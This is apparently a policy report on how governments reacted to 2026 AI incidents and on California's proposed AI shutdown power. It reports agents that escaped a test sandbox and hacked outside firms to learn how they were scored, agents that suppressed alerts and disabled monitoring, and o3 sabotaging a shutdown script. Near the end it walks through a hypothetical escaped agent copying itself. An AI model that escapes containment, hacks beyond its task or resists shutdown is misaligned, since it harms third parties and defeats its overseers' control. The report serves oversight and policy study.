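On 11 July 2026, eleven days after the Commerce Department lifted its last restrictions on Anthropic's models, OpenAI's AI agents began breaking into Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It ran them in a *sandbox*, an environment that should have been cut off from the outside world, but the agents found a way out and reached Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), they used stolen credentials and a software flaw that nobody had known about.

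METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Agents will apparently break into systems without any hostile purpose if doing so helps with their task.

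Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day. This was a loss of control only in the wider sense, because OpenAI could not stop the attack while unaware of it but could still contain the agents once it found out.

Other cases soon emerged. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The Australian government did not learn until 10 September that an online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June.

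Most politicians reacted to a resignation rather than to the July attack. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes dozens of politicians around the world calling for new rules after that, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. A resignation is easier to understand than a technical report, but Coxon's was weaker evidence because it showed how worried some developers were, whereas the attack had shown what their agents could do.

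### An accord in Washington, then an election

Some American measures reported after the July attack were not responses to it. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

The day before, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in a White House accord that developers should have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 25 September the administration had announced a channel with China for AI incidents, and on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new Super Intelligence Force. The federal testing unit changed its name again, to the Center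 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask whether changes in the unit's leadership and staff have weakened it (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

The accord has had at least one visible result. On 16 November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models from inside the company, and described this as meeting its commitments under the accord. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave confidential information out of its two public reports, but may not ask it to omit a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

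In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but objects that OpenAI had already promised more. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees. The accord, signed 17 days later, may therefore have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

The US elections on 3 November changed the balance in Congress. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had been a major factor in their choice. But that question combined several worries, and WilmerHale lists lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the ones candidates campaigned on. The podcast host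 Rob Wiblin cites a more direct finding, that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

Since the election, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill she wrote with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that intends to work out what caused an AI incident and brief Congress quickly. The caucus has contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, but it cannot compel companies to answer its questions.

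Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes, which suggests a stricter bill may lose the votes needed to override a veto. Wiblin points to other routes, such as adding money for the testing unit to the annual defence bill, or holding hearings in which company staff have to answer under oath.

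The US government did make binding rules that month on another AI issue. On 16 November, during a scandal over sales of Nvidia chips to China, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The department already had export law it could apply to a familiar adversary, but it had neither a law nor an adversary of that kind when an American company's agents escaped from a test.

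### California goes to court

State governments faced fewer political obstacles. Illinois pursued legislation through SB 315, and California adopted new AI laws and issued an executive order in September. California bills normally have to be introduced by February, so the July attack almost certainly was not the original reason for those laws.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in direct response to the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it oversaw such tests constantly. Bonta also alleges that the attack was one of 80 known incidents, a count that may combine attacks on outsiders with much smaller failures. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones.

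California's AI safety law, SB 53, fits the attack poorly because, in its original form, it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Bonta relied instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on *public nuisance*, an old doctrine against activities that endanger a whole community. Applying public nuisance to AI is an argument from analogy, and courts have disagreed about earlier attempts to extend the doctrine. A California court accepted it against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. The lead paint was still on the walls when the state sued, whereas the attack on Hugging Face ended in July, so California has to show that OpenAI's way of testing models is a continuing danger.

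To support that, Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. If the court punishes OpenAI mainly for what it published, other developers may publish less. A law requiring every developer to report would avoid that, because failing to report would also be an offence.

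Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, which is one way for a state to enforce a voluntary commitment. The law firm WilmerHale advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress and state officials. The advice is sensible, but it could make the next accord vaguer than this one.

### Burnham and the AISI letter

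In Britain, Andy Burnham answered questions about AI in Parliament on 9 September, the day after Coxon's warning spread. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that he accepted there were risks to national security but said AI could also make the country safer. He had already given Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the cabinet table. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he later admitted he "had to be persuaded" to do this and was extremely relieved that he had.

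His position changed much more after AISI's directors sent him a four-page letter on Sunday 29 November. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. They said current safety techniques had significant limitations, and The Straits Times quotes them as saying there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also warned, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only once it has begun.

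The last point matters most for the timing of a response. If the signs come that late, a government that waits for them loses the chance to act early, as in the calculation where evidence arrives after most of the harm is unavoidable. But the directors did not claim to know that self-improvement would run out of control. A lack of evidence that safeguards will work is a reason to test them further before relying on them, but it does not show that they will fail.

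Burnham published the letter the next day, and he will chair the new cabinet committee. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, lists the four principles he put to Parliament's Liaison Committee. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

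A government could turn the second and third principles into rules fairly easily. The first describes a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee, and the fourth would be very hard to reconcile with open-weight models. Yet one commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thinks Britain could gain influence by developing open-weight models.

Burnham wants the G20 to adopt the principles as a "Manchester Compact". G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, and AISI is to publish proposed standards for discussion before the previous G20 meeting, in Miami. 10 Downing Street also cites £500 million from the budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and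 protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but does not say how much goes to each.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On the night of Thursday 26 November, four days before Burnham spoke, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected an attempt to get into its systems. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that the department took several services offline as a precaution and confirmed on Saturday that the attack was deliberate. The DWP pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, and these payments continued as normal. Some of the affected systems held personal data, but the department found no evidence that anyone had taken customers' data.

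AI's part in the attack is much less certain. Burnham told the committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated AI tools, but later in the same answer said the government was confirming it. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Downing Street used only the word "suggested". The government has not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment, and it has not explained whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

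Speed alone is weak evidence that AI was involved, since criminals have used automated programs for decades. An attack that changed its method after each failure would be stronger evidence. Investigators may have seen one, but ministers have not said so. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* rightly warns against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding.

AI assistance is at least plausible, because the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. It describes attackers who connect AI models to ordinary hacking tools, so that the model can plan steps, examine the results and adapt its next attempt. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper. Repairing known flaws is therefore still a good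 defence, though organisations now have less time to do it.

Burnham used the DWP attack to support his warning about human control of AI, but it is poor evidence for the warning. If criminals used AI in the attack, the AI presumably did what they wanted. The attack on Hugging Face would have been a much better example, because nobody had told the agents to carry it out.

The attack is better evidence about the government's own defences. In January ministers admitted that they could not meet a target to secure all government organisations against known weaknesses by 2030. A wider National Cyber Action Plan had been delayed several times and is now due on 9 December. Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's defences and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will make essential services such as hospitals and water companies report serious attacks within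 24 hours. Ministers have so far promised only to review whether the same rules should apply to government services like the DWP's.

### The United Nations and other governments

Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. IPS Journal complains that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry, apart from the member states, and that nobody spoke for civil society. The briefing did not cover AI's effects on jobs and inequality because the council's mandate is peace and security. The complaint about who gets heard is fair, but a broader agenda would not have made it any easier to agree on loss of control.

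Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries made a more detailed proposal. They want common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to coordinate a collective response when AI systems cross dangerous capability thresholds. The proposal outlines a trigger for that response, but the countries would still have to agree on which test results would set it off. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, a separate response to the heads of state's joint statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, the campaigner Mark Brakel (2026) called for immediate pressure on companies.

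Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." This is a reasonable objection to detailed technical rules, which may require the wrong precautions, but it is weaker against measures that help people understand the technology. The biologists' halt of 1974, for example, gave them time to study a risk they didn't yet understand.

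The European Union and Australia also started by collecting evidence, the EU through information requests and Australia through an inquiry. Since August, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores a formal request or gives a false answer. A parliament or ministry without such a law depends more on the company's goodwill.

### Reaction times

The table counts days up to 2 December 2026. Except in the DWP row, day 0 is 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. Officials may have made less prominent statements earlier, so each figure for a first statement is an upper limit.

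| Government | First statement, at most | First voluntary measure | First binding measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55 days: Trump on guardrails | 70 days: White House accord | None on escaped agents by day 134 |
| California | 118 days: attorney general's statement | None comparable | Laws of September, normally in force from day 164; lawsuit on day 118 |
| United Kingdom | 50 days: Burnham in Parliament | 132 days: request for transparency, offer of evaluations | None by day 134 |
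| United Nations | 64 days: Security Council briefing | None by day 134 | None by day 134 |
| United Kingdom, after the DWP attack | 1 day: department announces disruption | Not applicable | 4 days: review ordered, covering government departments only |

These intervals reflect governments' reactions to other events as well as to the July attack. Burnham made his first statement about a day after Coxon's resignation and his second a day after the AISI letter. Britain can evidently respond quickly to a warning once the prime minister takes an interest in it. It took longer for anyone to treat the July attack as that kind of warning.

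The last row is so different because the DWP could switch off its own computers without asking anyone. When the computers belonged to a developer, ministers had to persuade, sue or legislate. If the length of the hacking tasks AI systems could complete doubled every five months, it was about 1.8 times as great by day 132 as on the day of the disclosure.

The federal government's reaction time, in the strict sense, has not ended, because the accord is not binding. This is not especially slow compared with responses to accidents in earlier decades. After Three Mile Island, American electricity companies took nine months to found their own inspectorate, but their reactors hardly changed in that time.

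### Who knew first

Governments were rarely the first to know. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, noticed it before the company whose agents had carried it out did. Anthropic's break-ins dated back as far as April, but the public didn't hear of them until the end of July. In the Australian case, the government learned of the access at least 72 days after it happened.

Developers also decided how much the official testers could see. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC. The British government replied that it was still working closely with Anthropic, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. Both accounts can be true, because AISI tests models by agreement and so gets access to some but not others. At the Liaison Committee, the MP Liam Byrne complained that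 Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

Early disclosure to government worked better in a case involving cryptography, the methods that keep messages and payments secret. On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI developers had told them about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate, widespread threat. The agencies did not name the affected systems. Withholding the names gives engineers time to replace the systems before criminals find the same weaknesses, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the agencies' assessment.

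This arrangement resembles aviation's system for reporting near misses, except that the developers chose when to report. It would fail in the case that matters most, when a company has a commercial reason to stay silent. A reporting duty would solve that problem, but OpenAI's experience in July showed that a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. If agents can disable the monitoring, even a cooperative company may be slow to notice.

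### The case for restraint

Some opponents of tighter rules point to competition. Amodei himself says that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker points out that while Anthropic was holding back its new models, Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. This is evidence that one company's restraint does not slow the others. It supports caution about a national speed limit, which would affect American companies but not Chinese ones. It gives much less reason to oppose incident reports, which take companies very little time.

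Competition with China is an argument for some rules. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the files of American models, and suggests that Congress require companies to prevent such theft before they train more powerful models. If he is right, weak security threatens the American lead more than a few weeks of testing would.

A second objection is that the developers asking for rules would benefit from them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because nobody has explained how to restrain officials who have a kill switch. He adds that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies shut out newcomers. The Fable order partly supports his first point, since officials suspended a model for 18 days on evidence they never published. His second is a good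 reason to apply rules only above a high level of revenue, as California does. But the developers' warnings could be true even if they would benefit from the rules. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model and the general release of new ones, which costs it money.

The critics have a stronger case when they call the scenarios vague. AISI's directors stressed their own uncertainty, and in the passages Burnham read out, neither they nor he named a finding that would warrant a particular measure. The harm so far is mostly familiar. The NCSC found attackers using known weaknesses, the DWP went on paying pensions, and the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody. Repairs, lawsuits and ordinary policing can deal with much of this. On that evidence, a government that spent the autumn on testing and defence did not obviously do too little.

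### The case that governments were slow

Supporters of faster action can reply that governments were late even with the least demanding measures. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025) complained that competing priorities had delayed the binding rules in Labour's manifesto. A year later Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent. Stuart Harvey, a software executive quoted by ITPro, thinks Britain should make transparency a condition of operating there.

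Governments could have required companies to report incidents without anyone having to believe in runaway AI. If Britain or the United States had done so in 2024, officials might have learned of Anthropic's earliest break-ins before July, in time to ask other developers to check their sandboxes. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the test behind that attack failed in a similar way to Anthropic's. The engineers at Three Mile Island had likewise not been warned about a similar earlier failure at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

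Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week, writes that it took an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from officials to get Burnham truly concerned, and that the delay reflects poorly on him. The criticism is fair about the summer, though when Burnham became prime minister in July, the country had no frontier AI law and one very capable testing institute.

Wiblin thinks even the new Congress will do far too little. He wants to slow AI development while models are around human level, to give developers time to check whether their systems are safe, and he considers disaster more likely than not without a slowdown. That estimate is his personal judgement, and the July attack does not establish it. He expects only another shock at least as alarming as July's to change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override him.

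He concludes that someone has to draft good legislation now, while there is still time to think about what it should permit. After such a shock, legislators who know little about AI may have only days or weeks to decide, and an angry public may want companies punished whether or not that makes anyone safer. People who reject his forecast can also accept this conclusion.

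## Emergency powers and shutdown orders for AI

An *emergency power* is legal authority to act at once, with the usual procedure shortened or postponed. In June 2026 American officials had no such power written for AI, so they used an export rule to take Fable 5 off the market. California may be the first government to replace such improvisation with a law. Its proposal would let the state order a developer to shut down a model before hearing the developer's objections, much as health officers, aviation regulators and bank supervisors can already act first and hear objections later.

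### What California proposes

Governor Gavin Newsom rejected a milder version of this in 2024, when he vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, he objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He had more evidence by 18 September 2026, when he signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which describes agents that hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". The order gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on whether a "kill switch" for frontier models was feasible and would work. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

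The agency consulted four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) for its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends a shutdown power. The report advises the legislature and has no legal force. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the AI. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* adds that the developer must also be unable or unwilling to contain the danger.

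The order would take effect immediately. A developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measures that remove the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, Cal OES would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

Legislators still have to decide which official signs the order. Cal OES is an obvious candidate because developers already report incidents to it, but it would then be investigating its own decisions. American aviation law avoids this conflict by letting the regulator, the FAA, ground aircraft while a separate board investigates accidents.

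Developers would do most of the work before any emergency. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that they would have to write containment plans with their cloud providers, covering how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would test the plans regularly and check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Such tests are worthwhile, since in 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. A shutdown switch is therefore safer if it works without the model's cooperation, for example by cutting off the model's computing power.

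The report would also shorten the time developers have to report a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Al Bayan reports a 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic dangers. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page sets the normal interval for developers' existing summaries of internal risks at three months, which is too long for an emergency.

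A shorter deadline helps only if companies notice incidents and agree that they have to report them. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a reporting period could hardly have started before then. Companies may also be unsure whether they have to report an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, at least partly because of uncertainty about what the Act covers. In his order, Newsom asked for a wider definition in California that would cover recent loss-of-control incidents.

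### A limit on self-improvement

The report's most unusual recommendation is a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Companies would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit that amount if the risks were catastrophic. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin calls the whole plan much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose.

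This power resembles a speed limit more than an emergency order, since it would apply for months or years and would not require anything to have gone wrong. Like other computing thresholds, a fixed cap would become less restrictive over time, because companies could do more research under it as their methods became more efficient. They could also describe automated research as product testing, so inspectors would have to examine the work itself.

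### How soon it could become law

On 23 November Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. The legislature returns on 7 December. In a regular session, California's constitution bars either house from acting on a new bill for 30 days unless three-quarters of its members agree to waive the wait. An ordinary law signed in December 2026 takes effect only in January 2028. Legislators can make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house, and Wiblin notes that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both.

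The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", and Anthropic has welcomed the report's treatment of independent evaluation. The new evaluators may take the longest to put in place, because they would need state licences and officials have until 1 May 2027 to publish the application procedure. Until some have qualified, California could have a shutdown power without licensed outsiders to say when to use it. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they can continue working with them. The report suggests that officials might assign evaluators to companies, which would reduce that pressure.

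### Shutdown bills in Congress

Members of Congress put forward emergency shutdown proposals in the same week of November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counts three proposals from California and Congress, none enacted. It objects that the triggers are undefined, the controls untested and the oversight weak. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any congressional proposal that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

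A federal law would cover developers in every state, but Congress has failed to pass similar emergency powers before. In 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed letting the president order emergency measures at vital computer networks for 30 days at a time. Opponents called the bill an internet kill switch, even though it required the least disruptive means feasible, a safeguard much like California's. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests. The senators then introduced a new version that barred its use to shut down the internet, but Congress never passed that either. Supporters of the AI proposals can expect the same suspicion, especially from people who distrust whoever is president.

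### What other emergency laws require

Officials who quarantine a traveller, ground an aircraft or close a bank also act before a court reviews their decision. The table gives the main American rules for each. "Grounding" means an emergency order like the one against the 737 MAX.

| Measure | Evidence that suffices | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal quarantine | Reasonable belief, based on specific facts, that a traveller has a listed disease | Until the person can no longer infect others | Health officials within 72 hours, then a medical reviewer on request; courts |
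| Grounding | The FAA's opinion that an emergency requires immediate action | Until the FAA withdraws the order | A federal appeals court, if someone affected asks |
| Closing a bank | Insolvency, inability to pay depositors, or very low capital | Permanent | A court, if the owners sue within a short period |
| California's AI proposal | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of lost control | Until the imminent danger has passed | A court, while the order stays in force |

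Courts review quarantine orders most quickly because quarantine takes away a person's liberty. In October 2014 the nurse Kaci Hickox returned from treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone, and officials in Maine wanted to keep her at home for the rest of the 21 days in which symptoms might appear. A judge found that they had not shown this to be necessary and ordered only monitoring, since people without symptoms do not pass on Ebola. The case shows that a court can apply a rule like "least restrictive means" within days, but the judge could rely on decades of knowledge about how Ebola spreads. A judge deciding whether restricting an AI agent would be as safe as switching it off would have much less evidence.

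Aviation law requires the least evidence for an emergency order, which is reasonable because an unnecessary grounding mostly costs money. But a low legal standard lets regulators act early without requiring them to, as the delay after the first 737 MAX crash showed.

Bank supervisors have the most measurable trigger. If a bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets or less, they must normally close it within 90 days. Silicon Valley Bank met every capital requirement on paper at the end of 2022, but on 9 March 2023 its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. California's bank regulator could close it the next morning because the law also let it act when a bank could not pay its depositors. If legislators find a numerical trigger for AI, they should likewise add a second trigger for dangers that the first doesn't cover.

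California already closes banks at a day's notice, so a power to shut down AI would be less new to the state than the term "kill switch" suggests. But the state's bank regulator has examiners who know the banks, and an insurer pays most depositors within days. AI has no comparable institution to keep a hospital's software running after a shutdown order.

### The case for strict limits

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that an AI emergency might justify special powers but worries that governors will claim those powers before an emergency has happened. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity and another 46% thought this at least moderately likely. Many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring an emergency under these laws, a governor may be able to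 suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property.

Events during the pandemic support this worry. In 2020, after Michigan's legislature refused to renew Governor Gretchen Whitmer's emergency powers under a newer law, she relied on a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. The state's supreme court struck down the 1945 law that October by a vote of 4–3. Within days, the state health department reissued many of the same restrictions under a different statute, so the ruling had less effect on daily life than on who was legally responsible for the restrictions.

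Pennsylvania's legislature voted in June 2020 to end the governor's emergency declaration, but the state's supreme court held that the resolution needed his signature. In May 2021, voters limited such declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Kentucky and Ohio also passed limits. The Cato article's main objection to these reforms is that they came after governors had used the powers, when opinions had already divided along party lines.

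It recommends that governors act only on objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and every renewal would need new evidence. Legislatures would also list the tools available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones.

American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. Everyone knows the trigger, the halt ends automatically, and no official has to decide anything. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020 without much controversy. Such a rule is possible because everyone accepts the index as a measure of prices. AI testers have no equivalent measure, but an AI law could still use observable events as triggers, such as an agent continuing to run after its operator has twice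 tried to stop it.

An independent finding is a good safeguard, but it could take too long if investigators started from scratch after a developer's call. Evaluators already working inside the company could make a finding within hours. Legislative approval suits a general state of emergency better than an order against one model. Legislators would be voting on evidence that might help criminals if discussed openly, so a judge who could hear it in private would be a better choice for approving renewals.

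Supporters of California's plan have a strong argument that having no emergency power at all would be worse, because without a narrow law, officials in a crisis will use a broad or unsuitable one. California's governor can already declare an emergency under a general law with no fixed time limit, and the state's Covid-19 emergency lasted almost three years. In 2020 federal health officials banned landlords nationwide from evicting many tenants, using a 1944 law that lists measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021, almost a year after it began. The Fable order stretched export law in a similar way.

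The Cato article largely agrees, since it also calls for writing the rules before anyone is tempted to abuse them. The remaining disagreement is about how an order ends. Under California's proposal, officials withdraw the order when the imminent danger has passed, which they may be slow to admit if the order was unpopular or mistaken. A fixed expiry would require them to prove that the danger continues. Adding one would do little harm, because officials with good evidence could renew the order.

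### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose California has passed the proposal and a company in San Francisco is testing an agent overnight. The agent escapes the test environment and installs a small control program on someone else's server. The program sends prompts to the model, which still runs on the company's computers, and carries out the instructions it returns. The program also installs copies of itself, and the number of copies doubles every four hours.

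| Hour | Copies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The agent leaves the test at 2 a.m. |
| 8 | 4 | A cloud provider reports strange traffic. The company recognises its agent, and the reporting period begins. |
| 10 | About 6 | The company ends the test and closes the accounts the copies were using. They switch to stolen customer accounts. |
| 12 | 8 | Two hospitals lose access to patient records. The company calls Cal OES. |
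| 14 | About 11 | An independent evaluator inside the company finds that copies are appearing faster than staff can close accounts. The company refuses to suspend its agent service because thousands of customers use it. |
| 16 | 16 | The state orders the company to suspend the agent service but lets it keep its ordinary chatbot running. The copies stop receiving instructions. |
| 20 | 16, inactive | The company asks a judge to lift the order, which stays in force during the hearing. |
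| 60 | None found | The company has reset the stolen accounts and added checks. The evaluator finds no more traffic from the copies, and the state withdraws the order. |

The legal deadline hardly matters here. The company could have waited until hour 32 and still met the 24-hour limit, but by then there would have been 256 copies, 16 times as many as when the state acted. With a 48-hour limit, it could have waited until hour 56, when the formula gives 16,384 copies. Real copies would probably run short of servers before then. Even so, a law requiring an immediate phone call, followed by a written report, would be much more useful than either deadline.

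The officials' hardest decision comes between hours 12 and 16. Two hospitals without records may fall far short of California's legal definition of a catastrophe, so officials would have to forecast the harm or rely on the risk of lost control. The risk of lost control is the stronger ground here because the company has tried and failed to stop the agent. The company's refusal to suspend the service also meets the condition that a developer cannot or will not act.

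The order looks obviously right partly because the table lists the number of copies. In a real incident, officials might know of only three, and the hospital failures might have another cause. The later investigation should therefore judge the decision by what officials knew at hour 16.

### What an order cannot reach

The state succeeded in this example because every copy depended on the company's computers. If the agent had taken the model's files and run them elsewhere, suspending the service would not have stopped those copies. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. Officials could still ask cloud providers to look for the files and close the accounts using them, but this would work only with providers they could identify and persuade.

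In a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research organisation, Michael Vermeer examined three ways governments could respond to an AI system that had already spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs that would hunt down the system. He found serious technical problems with all three, and the first two could do enormous harm themselves. A shutdown power is therefore most useful in the first hours, and protecting model files from theft is more useful than any order issued afterwards.

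State borders also limit this power. California could fine a Chinese developer or try to block its service in the state, but could not make its staff turn off servers in Shanghai. It has much more control over companies based in the state, which Wiblin argues could not move all their researchers elsewhere within months. He also argues that, with some limits, the rules could cover companies that only do business in California. In 2023 the Supreme Court let the state ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were elsewhere. Stopping a training run in a Texas data centre would go further than regulating sales, so a developer or the federal government could plausibly challenge it. Wiblin considers the courts a bigger risk to the plan than Congress.

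Even a justified shutdown order can harm people who depend on the service. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Losing an AI service would usually be less serious, since the computers themselves would still work, but the disruption could still continue after officials withdrew the order. This is a good reason to suspend one function first, as in the San Francisco example, and to require hospitals and power companies to plan for working without AI.

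A criminal who forged a shutdown order could disable thousands of businesses at once, so companies would need a quick way to confirm that an order came from the state.

### What rehearsals have shown

Governments rehearsed for a pandemic before Covid-19, and the rehearsals found many of the problems that later mattered. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British exercise simulating an influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that the country's preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". When Covid-19 arrived, the government had carried out only 8 of the report's 22 recommendations, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

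In the American exercise Crimson Contagion, which ended in August 2019, officials from 19 federal agencies and 12 states faced a fictional new influenza virus from China that would kill 586,000 Americans. Participants could not agree which agency was in charge, and states did not know how to request scarce equipment. The draft report was ready in October, about two months before the first reports from Wuhan, so officials had little time to correct anything. The failure of British ministers is harder to excuse because they had three years and a clear list.

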